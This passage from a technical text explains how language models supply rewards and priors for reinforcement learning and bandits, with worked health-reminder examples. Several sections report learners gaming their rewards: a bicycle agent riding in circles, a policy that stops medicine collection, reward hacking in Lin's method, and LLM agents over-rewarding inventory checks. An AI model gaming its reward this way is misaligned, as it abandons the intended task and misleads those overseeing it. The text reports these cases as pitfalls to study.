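In a bandit, every message receives its own reward. In other tasks, the reward comes only after a series of actions, each of which changes the situation, called the state, for the next. Suppose the reminder programme also helps patients renew their prescriptions. A patient has to request the renewal, wait until the pharmacy has it ready and collect the medicine, and the programme receives a reward of 1 only at collection. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, all rewards count equally.

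Until the first success, every run has a return of zero, so the return does not distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row with three options each time, random choices succeed about once in 59,000 runs. Even after a success, the return does not show which of the ten choices mattered, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

A language model can help by rewarding intermediate steps. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, used a small grid world in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. A reward model built from a language model's judgements rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which the task itself did not. The agent trained on it reached a high success rate in far fewer steps than an agent with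 only the final reward.

### From scoring behaviour to distilled rewards

In an early version of this approach, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function in *Reward Design with Language Models*. They gave it a description of the task, the user's objective and a text account of what the learner did, then asked whether the learner had met the objective. A small program turned the answer into a reward of 0 or 1. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the learner accepts or rejects it, GPT-3 needed only one example with a short explanation to produce accurate rewards. Across this game, some two-player matrix games and a negotiation task, the trained agents met the user's objective 35% more accurately on average than agents trained with baseline rewards. In a pilot study, ten people rated agents trained on their own objective as better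 aligned than agents trained on a different one.

The rewards in these tests were hard to write down rather than sparse. Both kinds of game last one step. In the negotiation, GPT-3 judged the outcome of the whole conversation, so the learner still had to work out which remarks had led to the reward.

Judging every step of a long task with a language model usually takes too much computation. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) instead uses distillation, training a small model to reproduce a large one's judgements. Its system, ONI, trains an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game that can take tens of thousands of steps to win. Llama 3.1 8B labels the game's text messages as helpful or unhelpful, and a small network learns from the labels while the agent is still playing. Over two billion steps, the language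 model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent saw, and the network supplied the reward for the rest.

Zheng and colleagues tested ONI on three sparse tasks: finding a character called the Oracle, and reaching the staircase on the third or fourth level. An agent that learned from the task's reward alone failed completely at all three. ONI did well on all of them and matched Motif, an earlier system, on the two staircase tasks. Motif first needs a billion steps of play collected with the help of the game's detailed score, while ONI labels only its own experience. With only 1% of the labels, the version of ONI with the small network held up, while a version that looked up labelled messages did much worse.

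Klissarov and colleagues compared four ways of getting a reward on web tasks, the word game Wordle, NetHack and simulated robot control. In three of them, the language model scored each observation, wrote reward code, or compared pairs of observations, from which a network then learned a reward. The fourth measured how similar an observation's embedding was to the goal's. Only the comparisons worked in all four settings. Later projects have mostly kept the comparisons or the code and tried to limit the damage from wrong judgements, and several rely on a result from 1999.

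### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to a task to guide the learner is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising state $s$ is. The learner gets an extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

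$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run starts. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

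Suppose a language model rates a prescription 0.1 when it has not been requested, 0.4 when it has been requested and 0.7 when it is ready at the pharmacy. The final state, collected, gets 0 by rule, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. On the direct route, the first two steps earn extra rewards of 0.26 and 0.23. The last step earns 1 from the task and loses 0.7, for a net 0.3. The discounted return is 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.23 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.71, compared with 0.81 without shaping. The table also includes two other routes and a column for when the language model gets the ratings backwards (0.7, 0.4 and 0.1).

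| Route | Task reward alone | Sensible ratings | Backward ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, ready, collect | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| The same, but the request lapses once | 0.66 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| Never requests | 0 | −0.10 | −0.70 |

The order of the routes is the same in every column, but the columns differ in how soon the learner is rewarded for progress. With sensible ratings, requesting the renewal earns 0.26 at once. With backward ratings it earns −0.34, and the learner has to find out from later rewards that the request was worth making.

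The rule about the final state matters in tasks that can run out of time. If a month ended with the medicine still at the pharmacy and the 0.7 still counted, the programme would be rewarded for nearly finishing. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language model agents, proves the theorem for tasks of fixed length. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the expected return only by the average potential of the starting states. The paper's experiments set every potential to zero, so they don't test whether shaping helps. The 1999 paper also proves that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless one knows more about the task.

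### Why a potential behaves like a prior

Many learners keep a table of action values. $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and Q-learning updates it after each step at a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose values $Q'$ start higher by $\Phi(s)$. As long as $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, the two make the same correction:

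$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a)$$

The gap between the tables therefore never changes. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, it doesn't affect which action looks best there, and the two learners behave identically under any of the usual rules for choosing actions.

Shaping with a language model's ratings amounts to using them as starting values, which experience then replaces. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old value, so after 22 updates about a tenth of the starting value is left. (This ignores the starting values of later states, which also enter the updates.) The ratings lack a prior scale, which would indicate how much confidence to place in each one. The learning rate sets how fast they fade, so a confident rating fades as fast as a wild guess.

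A potential over states also doesn't help in a single-step bandit, which needs a prior that differs between arms. All three reminders start from the same state and end the task, so each would get the same extra reward, $-\Phi(s)$.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how long a learner takes to find it. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, the number of steps a learner needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. Optimistic starting values avoid this in tasks without randomness. Pessimistic priors cause a smaller version of the same problem in bandits.

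### Rewards simply added to the task

ONI multiplies its learned reward by a constant and adds it to the game's own reward, so the added rewards do not cancel out. Suppose the programme earned 0.4 for each step a prescription is marked as requested and 0.7 for each step it is ready at the pharmacy. The direct route would return 0.4 + 0.63 + 0.81 = 1.84. Leaving the medicine at the pharmacy forever would return 6.7, so the best policy would be to prevent its collection.

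In a case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead, because circling kept earning the shaping reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that rewards written by language models have the same weakness. Bonuses at every step can favour long runs and late finishes. Giving a bonus only once per milestone stops it from accumulating, but can still change which runs earn the most reward.

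In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language model agents look back over each run of a text game and rate every action as +1 or −1. In a cooking game, the agents gave +1 to 81% of their checks on what they were carrying, and an agent trained on these ratings spent 24% of its actions on such checks. To correct this, the researchers' method, MISE, adds a reward that is higher when the agent's average rating for a run agrees with the run's actual score.

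Across three benchmarks, Llama 3 8B succeeded on 23% of the test tasks before training. Training on the task's reward alone gave 22%, adding the ratings raised this to 27%, and adding the agreement reward as well raised it to 30%. In these tests, adding a biased reward was therefore better than using the sparse one alone. However, the agreement reward is a loose check because it uses only the average for the run, so too much credit for one kind of action can hide too little for another.

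### Potentials from unreliable judgements

In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025), a language model compares pairs of consecutive states and picks the state in each pair that is closer to the goal. A network learns a score $\sigma(s)$ that fits these choices, and the reward for a step is the change in score, $\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$.

The method is designed to give little reward where the language model's answers are inconsistent. The model answers each question several times, and if it picks one state in a share $c$ of its answers, the score difference that best fits that pair alone is $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. This is 1.39 for four answers out of five, 0.41 for three out of five, and 0 for an even split.

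The 1999 theorem doesn't cover these rewards, although Lin calls them potential-based, because the formula leaves out $\gamma$ and the learner gets no reward from the task itself. If the final state had a score of zero, every run from the same start would earn the same undiscounted total, and there would be nothing to learn. The method works because the final score is not zero, which means that the language model's scores also define success. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, note that such a method can settle on a suboptimal policy. Lin had to add a penalty for each step to prevent reward hacking, where the learner exploits the reward without doing the task.

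Lin tested the method in grid worlds with zero, one or two locked doors and on three simulated robot tasks. One baseline used the score itself as the reward, and the other used each task's standard hand-written reward. The table shows how often the language models ranked two states correctly in the grid worlds, followed by how often the learned scores did.

| Grid world | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
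|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked door | 69%, 77% | 76%, 89% | 93%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
| One locked door | 54%, 55% | 65%, 74% | 89%, 97% | 98%, 98% |
| Two locked doors | 58%, 66% | 60%, 66% | 90%, 96% | 99%, 99% |

The scores are mostly more accurate than the language model answers they are based on, probably because the network averages over similar states. With answers from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, agents rewarded with score differences learned fastest in the grid worlds and ended with the highest return. With one answer per pair from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, no method learned the tasks with locked doors. Using five Mixtral answers per pair helped a good deal. Score differences then worked better than both the single-answer version and the score used directly in all four tasks Lin tried.

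In a further test with two locked doors, Lin took correct rankings and flipped 40% of them at random. Using one answer per pair gave a return of zero, while using ten gave nearly the highest possible return. Because the errors were independent, the majority of ten answers would be right for 63% of pairs, wrong for 17% and tied for the rest. A real model, however, may repeat the same mistake, as Zou and Liu found with elicited coefficients. If it did so in all ten answers, the reward would be large and wrong.

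Something like this may have happened with the Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. Lin's prompt asked which of two states had the higher speed. The weaker models' answers then rewarded going faster rather than just going forward, and using differences in score as the reward worked less well than using the score itself. Repeating the question would not have helped, because the prompt itself was flawed.

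Müller and Kudenko keep the task's own reward and set the final potential to zero, so the theorem does apply. A small vision language model compares pairs of images against a written goal, and a network turns the comparisons into potentials between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the last step is always worth at least 0.1 after subtracting the potential. The labels take little compute and are often inaccurate, but they still made learning faster in simulated robot-arm and kitchen tasks. Wrong labels can slow learning but can't change which policy is best, so a small model is good enough. *World Potential Model* (2026) also turns pretrained world knowledge into potentials that track progress.

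Potentials can also come from a plan. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked a language model for a list of subgoals, such as picking up a key and opening a door, and used the number completed as the potential. This made several standard algorithms learn faster. When they asked for every movement, the plans consistently failed to reach the goal and were no use for shaping. They fixed this by adding a checker that rejected impossible moves and prompted the model again.

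### Fitting a model's factors to the final score

Some tasks have a detailed score that arrives only at the end. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, have GPT-4o write code that calculates a handful of performance factors $\phi(s,a)$ at each step. For a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, the factors included its height, its stability and how safely it moved. A neural network $f$ then learns to turn the factors into step rewards that add up to the final score $R$ of each run:

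$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} f\big(\phi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

In the reminder programme, $R$ might be the number of doses a patient took in a month, and the factors might include replies, pill-bottle openings and ignored messages. The language model selects factors that could matter, and their coefficients are estimated from the data. In direct elicitation, the model supplies the coefficients too.

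If the fit is exact, the step rewards of every run add up to its true score, so the ranking of runs doesn't change. Qu and colleagues prove better learning guarantees for their method than for regression on raw states, but they assume that the factors contain everything the true reward depends on. This assumption is the method's weak point, because the code may leave out a factor. If messages annoy patients and no factor measures annoyance, the regression will attribute the effect of annoyance to whichever factors correlate with it.

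GPT-4o drafts several versions of the code, merges them, and corrects the result until it runs on sample states. Without the check on sample states, between 0% and 40% of the programs ran, depending on the task. The next table compares the factors with the raw state description by their average correlation with the true reward at each step.

| Task | Numbers in raw state | Correlation | Number of factors | Correlation |
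|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 6 agents | 26 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Predators and prey, 6 agents | 28 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| Running robot | 17 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid standing up | 376 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.49 |

Qu and colleagues ran the method five times on each of four simulated robot tasks and six tasks with up to 30 agents. It outperformed methods that divide up the final score without a language model, and on some tasks it beat agents that received the true reward at every step. Much of the benefit seems to come from the choice of factors. When Qu and colleagues replaced the network with a plus or minus sign for each factor, the agent still did better than one that learned from the final score alone.

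These rewards were delayed but not sparse, because the final score in each test was the sum of detailed step rewards that the experimenters had hidden. Even a failed run therefore returned an informative score. If the score recorded only whether a patient had collected a prescription, most early runs might return zero, and the regression would have little to fit.

### Measuring uncertainty about reward code

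A language model can also write the complete reward function as code, including its weights. Eureka, a system from 2023, trains an agent on every candidate function, then feeds the results back to the language model to get an improved version. Each test is a full training run, so the search takes a lot of compute.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, cut the number of runs by checking how much candidate reward functions agree. DeepSeek-V3 writes several candidates for the same task, each made of components such as the distance to a target or a penalty for spinning. A component's uncertainty is roughly one minus the share of candidates that contain a near match. For example, if eight out of ten candidates reward closeness to the target and only one penalises spinning, the first component has an uncertainty of 0.2 and the second 0.9.

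Before any training, the process drops candidate reward functions that repeat the same components. It then allows more tuning runs for functions with uncertain components, which may contain a new idea. A numerical optimiser sets the weights, because language models proved poor at it. In three quarters of the cases where Eureka's rewards got worse from one round to the next, the language model had changed only the weights.

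The table covers 35 simulated robot tasks. It shows the average number of training runs each method needed to reach its best reward. The performance figures compare the methods using equal numbers of runs. For the Isaac tasks, these figures are scaled so that 0 is the result with a sparse reward and 1 is the result with a human-written reward. For the other tasks, they are success rates.

| Benchmark | Runs, Eureka | Runs, Yang and colleagues | Performance, Eureka | Performance, Yang and colleagues |
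|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, 9 tasks | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Dexterity, 20 tasks | 80.1 | 57.8 | 47% | 68% |
| ManiSkill2, 6 tasks | 98.7 | 32.3 | 45% | 79% |

Yang and colleagues report that their process needs 52.4% of Eureka's training runs and 46.6% of its rounds with the language model. The 52.4% figure weights the three benchmarks equally. Weighting each task equally gives about 61%, which is still a large reduction. They also report a 132% improvement on Isaac, but the scores in the table give 113%.

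Candidates can agree and still be wrong. Some of the rarest components were among the most useful. On a task with a robot hand, for example, the trained agent did worse without a penalty on spinning that few candidates contained. A mistake that every candidate shares is more worrying, because it has low uncertainty and the process therefore uses the fewest tuning runs on it. The final training runs would probably expose such a mistake in a simulator with a reliable measure of success, but a health programme can't train forty policies on its patients to detect it.

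### Rewards written from a health programme's priorities

In the tasks so far, the language model's reward helped reach a goal that the task already had. In public health, a language model may write the reward that defines the goal. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages every week to mothers and expectant mothers, and health workers can phone a limited number of them to encourage listening. Researchers treat this as a restless bandit, in which each woman is an arm with a state, listening a lot or a little, that can change whether or not anyone calls her. The usual solution ranks the women by how much a call would add to their future reward. If the reward function counts listening by low-income women double, they move up the list and get more calls.

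In 2024, Behari and colleagues presented the Decision-Language Model, which lets a health worker state a priority in ordinary words. A language model writes candidate reward functions, a simulator estimates who would benefit under each, and the model picks the one that seems to fit the priority best.

In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) found that these choices can affect groups very unequally. When a request named two groups, such as older women and women with little education, the language model sometimes picked a reward function that helped one group far more than the other. Sometimes it picked one that was worse for both groups than another candidate on its list. Requests with a single priority also had side effects. In one case, a reward that favoured low-income women reduced the benefit to highly educated women, whom the request did not mention.

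In the Social Choice Language Model, the remedy Verma and colleagues propose, the language model writes candidate reward functions and a separate program chooses among them. The program scores each candidate on each priority and combines the scores by a rule that the user picks. Suppose one function would raise listening by 20% among older women and 2% among low-income women, while another would raise it by 10% and 9%. Adding the gains favors the first function, while multiplying them or comparing only each function's smaller gain favors the second. Verma and colleagues also prove that if every score is within a factor of 0.9 of the truth in either direction, the chosen function loses at most 19% of the best achievable combined score.

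They tested this with Gemini Pro on simulated programmes of 2,100 women, with 210 calls in each of 12 rounds. The women's features and how much they listened without calls came from ARMMAN's records. The effects of calls were synthetic, because there had been too few real calls to estimate them well. In the table, the gain is the summed change in listening for the groups named in the request. The unintended shift measures how far the benefits moved between the other groups.

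| Method | Gain for named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| The same, with a request to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| The same, with avoiding shifts as a scored objective | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the gain. Scoring them separately cut the shift by about two thirds without any loss to the named groups. Part of this reduction is expected, because the program selects functions by the same measure of shift that the table reports. The sizes of the effects also depend on the invented responses to calls, so they are not a forecast for ARMMAN.

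Potential-based shaping can't guard against mistakes here, because it preserves the best policy and the new reward is meant to change it. If the code misreads a priority, more data won't correct the error, because the women's listening records will only show how well the programme is pursuing the wrong goal. Someone has to check who gains and who loses, and the scoring program makes that easier for income, education and age, the three features in the data. The scores would not show whether a new reward had moved calls away from speakers of a minority language.

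## How can a language model prior be tested?

Testing a prior requires problems whose answers the tester has or can get. In their audit of November 2026, Zou and Liu used six such problems and then 18 more selected by a fixed rule. They elicited priors for regression coefficients from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lighter model. In each trial, they fitted a regression to a small random sample of records, often only 20, and measured its prediction error on other records. For the four benchmarks with numerical outcomes, they used the same 100 random splits for every prior.

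The elicited prior was compared with several priors centred on zero. One had a fixed variance of 1, and the others took their scale from the sample. The percentages below compare the elicited prior with whichever of these did best on each benchmark (for the breast cancer data, the one with variance 1). This is a strict test, because an analyst wouldn't know in advance which would do best. All figures are for 20 training records. The first four rows give root mean squared error and the last three give log loss.

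| Benchmark | Prior from | Best prior centred on zero | Elicited prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | Gemini | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California houses, simulated prices | Claude | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | Claude | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California houses, real prices | Claude | 1.726 | 2.160 | +25% |
| Breast cancer | Claude | 0.279 | 0.247 | −11% |
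| Breast cancer | Gemini | 0.279 | 0.323 | +16% |
| Random coefficients | Claude | 0.630 | 0.725 | +15% |

The elicited prior's clearest gain on real prices is in New York, but that gain shrinks to 2.2% with 50 records and disappears by 100. On houses similar to those in the training sample, the prior only ties with the best alternative, so nearly all of the gain comes from unusual houses.

Unusual houses also explain the reversal on the real California data. When houses with features far outside the training sample are excluded, Claude's prior has the lowest error, 0.686 against 0.705 for the best prior centred on zero. The prior with the lowest error on the full data had the worst coefficient estimates. A programme should therefore decide which errors matter before seeing any results.

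For the last row, Zou and Liu drew the true coefficients at random before asking the model, so the feature names carried no information and a confident prior was bound to do harm. Learning the prior's scale from the data cut the extra log loss from 0.095 to 0.023, and mixing the elicited prior with a vague one cut it to 0.010.

### Eighteen problems chosen by rule

The 18 further problems range from concrete strength to bike rentals, and Gemini supplied all the priors. With 20 records, the elicited prior clearly lowered the error on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It changed the error by less than 4% in either direction on eight, and raised it by 8.8% to 57% on four. The median change was an increase of just under 1%. Two of the four problems where the error rose used synthetic data whose descriptions do not explain how the data were generated, but the other two used real measurements.

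Even the count of six might change if the priors were elicited again. Two of the datasets were listed twice, and Zou and Liu elicited new priors for the copies. For the dataset on the energy use of buildings, the gain was 7.4% with the first priors and zero with the second.

They also used these problems to compare the mixture with the gate, which accepts or rejects the whole prior. They measured relative regret, the extra prediction error compared with the best option available for each problem. Relative regret was at most 7.5% for the mixture and 13.9% for the gate. The gate did worst on a problem where it nearly always rejected a prior that would have cut the error by an eighth. When the gate accepted the harmful air-quality prior described earlier, its relative regret was 12.5%.

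Estimating the scale from the data also limits the damage, reducing it from 57% to 2% in the worst of the 18 cases. But on the four benchmarks with numerical outcomes, the resulting 90% posterior intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients after 20 records, compared with 90% to 94% for the prior centred on zero with variance 1. This matters more for a bandit than for a forecaster, because Thompson sampling draws from this posterior and would therefore explore too little.

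### What the controls can show

A language model may have a low error on a public dataset because it memorised the data. Its score would then overstate how well it would do for a new reminder programme, whose records nobody has published.

Hiding the feature names is the simplest control. As described earlier, both models then give answers at or near zero. On the New York data, the prior with names had 5.7% lower error than the one without, so the benefit came from the names and not from shrinking coefficients in general. The control cannot show whether a model understands the features or recalls memorised coefficients, because it needs the names for both.

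Testing a model on data from after its knowledge cutoff rules out the possibility that it memorised the records. The New York sales date from May and June 2026, and Gemini's documented knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The model may still have drawn on stable facts from its training, such as that larger houses cost more, but this is the kind of knowledge a language model prior is meant to supply.

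Zou and Liu tested what the model's answers depend on by giving the New York columns neutral names and attaching the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 shuffles, the prior followed the descriptions. One of these priors was more than twice as far from the truth as the original prior and did 10% worse than the prior with variance 1. The model's answers therefore depended on the descriptions, though this doesn't show that it reasoned about them. The control needs neutral names because informative ones can override the descriptions.

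The most informative control uses coefficients that follow from a formula. Zou and Liu generated data on the pressure drop in a pipe, the speed of a particle sinking through a fluid, and a firm's costs. The prompt described each setting and the range of each variable but left out the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave exactly zero to every irrelevant feature. The centres of its priors correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the correct coefficients, but their sizes were well off. These centres were only 35% to 54% closer to the coefficients fitted to the full data than the near-zero ones it gave when the names were removed. The test rules out recall of the coefficients but not of the formulas, which are in textbooks. For a reminder programme, the result suggests trusting a model more on whether a feature matters, and in which direction, than on how much it matters.

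### Shared errors and unreliable intervals

Zou and Liu subtracted the true coefficients from each answer and correlated the resulting errors. The average correlations were between 0.92 and 0.99, whether they compared repeated draws, rephrased prompts or models from different companies. Part of this is automatic, since two models that answered zero for every coefficient would have identical errors. Even so, the shared errors mean that averaging cannot help, and the average of 20 draws from Gemini was no closer to the truth than a single draw. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, came much closer on the California benchmark with simulated prices, but its remaining errors correlated at 0.96 with those of the other two models. If three chatbots all predict a reply rate of 0.6, their agreement is therefore closer to one independent estimate than to three.

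Much of the shared error comes from reporting single-feature effects instead of joint ones. On the diabetes data, the models' answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with single-feature effects and at 0.44 to 0.61 with joint effects. The answers are still useful, because centring the prior instead on single-feature effects estimated from the 20 training records gave 7% to 13% more error on all four benchmarks with numerical outcomes. A language model can thus stand in for a large survey of simple associations, but a contextual bandit with correlated features needs more than that.

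The coverage of the stated intervals was erratic. Claude's 95% intervals covered all ten coefficients on the diabetes data, while Gemini's covered one in ten on the breast cancer data. Hobor and colleagues found more uniform overconfidence in the test described earlier, with coverage between 9% and 44%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%. More reasoning widened the intervals without clearly improving coverage. The models also underestimated percentages from an American health survey, with a median estimate of 18% compared with a true median of 40%.

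Conformal prediction can repair such intervals if some true answers are available. Suppose the programme has 19 past messages with known reply rates. It asks the model to estimate each rate with a 95% interval, then divides the error in each estimate by the width of its interval. If the largest ratio is 1.5, that becomes the multiplier, and a new answer of 0.6 with an interval from 0.5 to 0.7 becomes 0.6 plus or minus 0.3. Hobor and colleagues typically found multipliers of 2 to 5. By their formula, the multiplier applies on each side of the centre, so the intervals become four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as they describe. They recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, but a 95% guarantee requires 19. The guarantee also assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, so it may not hold for a new kind of message.

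### From regression to rewards

None of these benchmarks involved choosing actions, so applying the findings to rewards is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for overconfidence and shared errors, which appeared in both studies or across many problems. The size of the gains is less likely to carry over, because Zou and Liu split existing records at random, whereas in a bandit the prior influences which records are collected.

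Accuracy is also only a proxy for good decisions. A prior that overestimates the reply rates of all three reminders by 0.2 could fail every coverage test and still rank them correctly, while one that is off by only 0.05 could swap the best two. A test of a reward prior should therefore estimate how many replies the reminders chosen using the prior would bring.

### Estimating a policy from old records

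Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have done, using records from an old one. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare three ways of doing it. The direct method averages a model's predicted rewards for the actions the new policy would take. Inverse propensity weighting uses only the real rewards, weighted as in the earlier example of the nurses. The doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors:

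$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_k,\pi(x_k)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_k=\pi(x_k)\}}{e_{a_k}(x_k)}\,\big(r_k-\hat r(x_k,a_k)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $e$ is the recorded chance of the action, and the indicator is 1 when the old and new policies agree.

In a hypothetical programme with 200 recipients, half took their medicine regularly. Each recipient had a one in four chance of being sent the tally message. It went to 30 regular patients, of whom 21 replied, and to 20 irregular patients, of whom 6 replied. A language model had predicted beforehand that 0.8 of regular patients and 0.5 of irregular patients would reply. The true rates are 0.7 and 0.3, so sending the tally to everyone would give an average reply rate of 0.50.

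| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | (100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.5) / 200 | 0.65 |
| Inverse propensity | 4 × 27 / 200 | 0.54 |
| Doubly robust | 0.65 + 4 × (27 − 34) / 200 | 0.51 |

The 34 is the number of replies the model predicted from the 50 people who got the tally. The correction of −0.14 tests the prior because it estimates how far the model overrates this policy. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to −0.01, so 50 sends are barely enough to detect an error of 15 percentage points. The doubly robust estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.09 for inverse propensity weighting, because the predictions account for some of the difference between patients.

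The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the recorded chances are right. Dudík and colleagues also require that the predictions not depend on the records used for the evaluation. A prior elicited in advance meets this condition, but including any of those records in the prompt, such as last month's results, would violate it.

In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe problems they met with this kind of evaluation while working on push notifications. With five equally likely messages, a fixed policy matches only about a fifth of the records, and the resulting noise can be much larger than any plausible improvement. They also found that a carelessly computed interval could make every candidate look significant when none was.

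A single estimate also scores only a fixed policy, whereas a prior is meant to speed up learning. Replay can measure whether it does. A bandit goes through a randomised log in order and chooses a message for each recipient. If its choice matches the logged one, it sees the reward. Otherwise, it skips the record. Lee and colleagues use replay to compare rewards, but a programme could also run it once with the elicited prior and once with a prior centred on zero. Because replay discards most of the data, Lee and colleagues advise interpreting only the shape and order of the learning curves.

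### When the log has gaps

None of this works where the old policy never took an action. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that inverse propensity weighting is then wrong by exactly the expected reward the new policy would get from the untried actions, even with unlimited data. If the programme had never sent the tally to irregular patients, the estimate for sending it to everyone would settle at 0.35 instead of 0.50. The direction of the error depends on the arbitrary choice of reward scale. With a reply scored as 0 and a silence as −1, the same policy would be estimated at −0.15 when its true value is −0.50, so the untested action would look better than it is.

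The doubly robust estimate uses the model's prediction where data are missing and settles at 0.60. The half of the estimate that covers irregular patients comes from the prior rather than from data, so it cannot test the prior for those patients. Sachdeva and colleagues consider banning untested actions, extrapolating rewards to them, and allowing only policies that rarely use them. They found the last particularly effective.

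A better test is to hide an action that people did take. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) did something close to this with hospital records. Five language models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted what patients' blood potassium or sodium would have been after a different dose from the one they received, and a fixed formula turned each prediction into a reward. Mandyam and colleagues added these predictions to the records of patients on low doses, then estimated the value of the policy used for patients on high doses, whose real outcomes they had held back. The predictions cut the estimate's error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium.

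These cases are favourable because doctors understand well how both treatments work. The best model differed between the two tasks, and averaging the two best models did not improve on the best one, as one would expect if they share errors. A programme could run the same test by hiding the results of the family message from a model and asking it to predict them. Success would be encouraging for similar messages, but it would not validate a prediction about a message that nobody is allowed to send.

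### Correcting many predictions with a few real replies

Prediction-powered inference combines a language model's predictions for many people with real outcomes for a few. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}\left(r_j-\lambda g_j\right)$$

The estimate uses $U$ people with only a prediction $g_j$ and $L$ people with both a prediction and a real reward $r_j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the predictions. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the predictions are.

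Suppose a model's predictions for the tally message average 0.60 over 1,000 patients. The programme sends the message to 50 others, chosen at random, and 24 of them reply, a rate of 0.48. The model's average prediction for those 50 was 0.62, so it was 0.14 too high. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate for all patients is 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. This is below the observed 0.48 because the model's predictions were slightly higher for the 50 sampled patients than for the other 1,000.

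How much this helps depends on the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With the best choice of $\lambda$, a correlation of 0.8 would make the 50 real replies as informative as about 128. Correlations that high are rarely possible with yes-or-no replies. If half the patients reply 70% of the time and the other half 30%, even predictions that give each patient's exact probability of replying have a correlation of only 0.4 with the outcomes, which makes the 50 replies as informative as about 59. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also found only marginal gains from the standard method where a language model's preferences correlated weakly with people's, and warns that there may be no gain in small samples.

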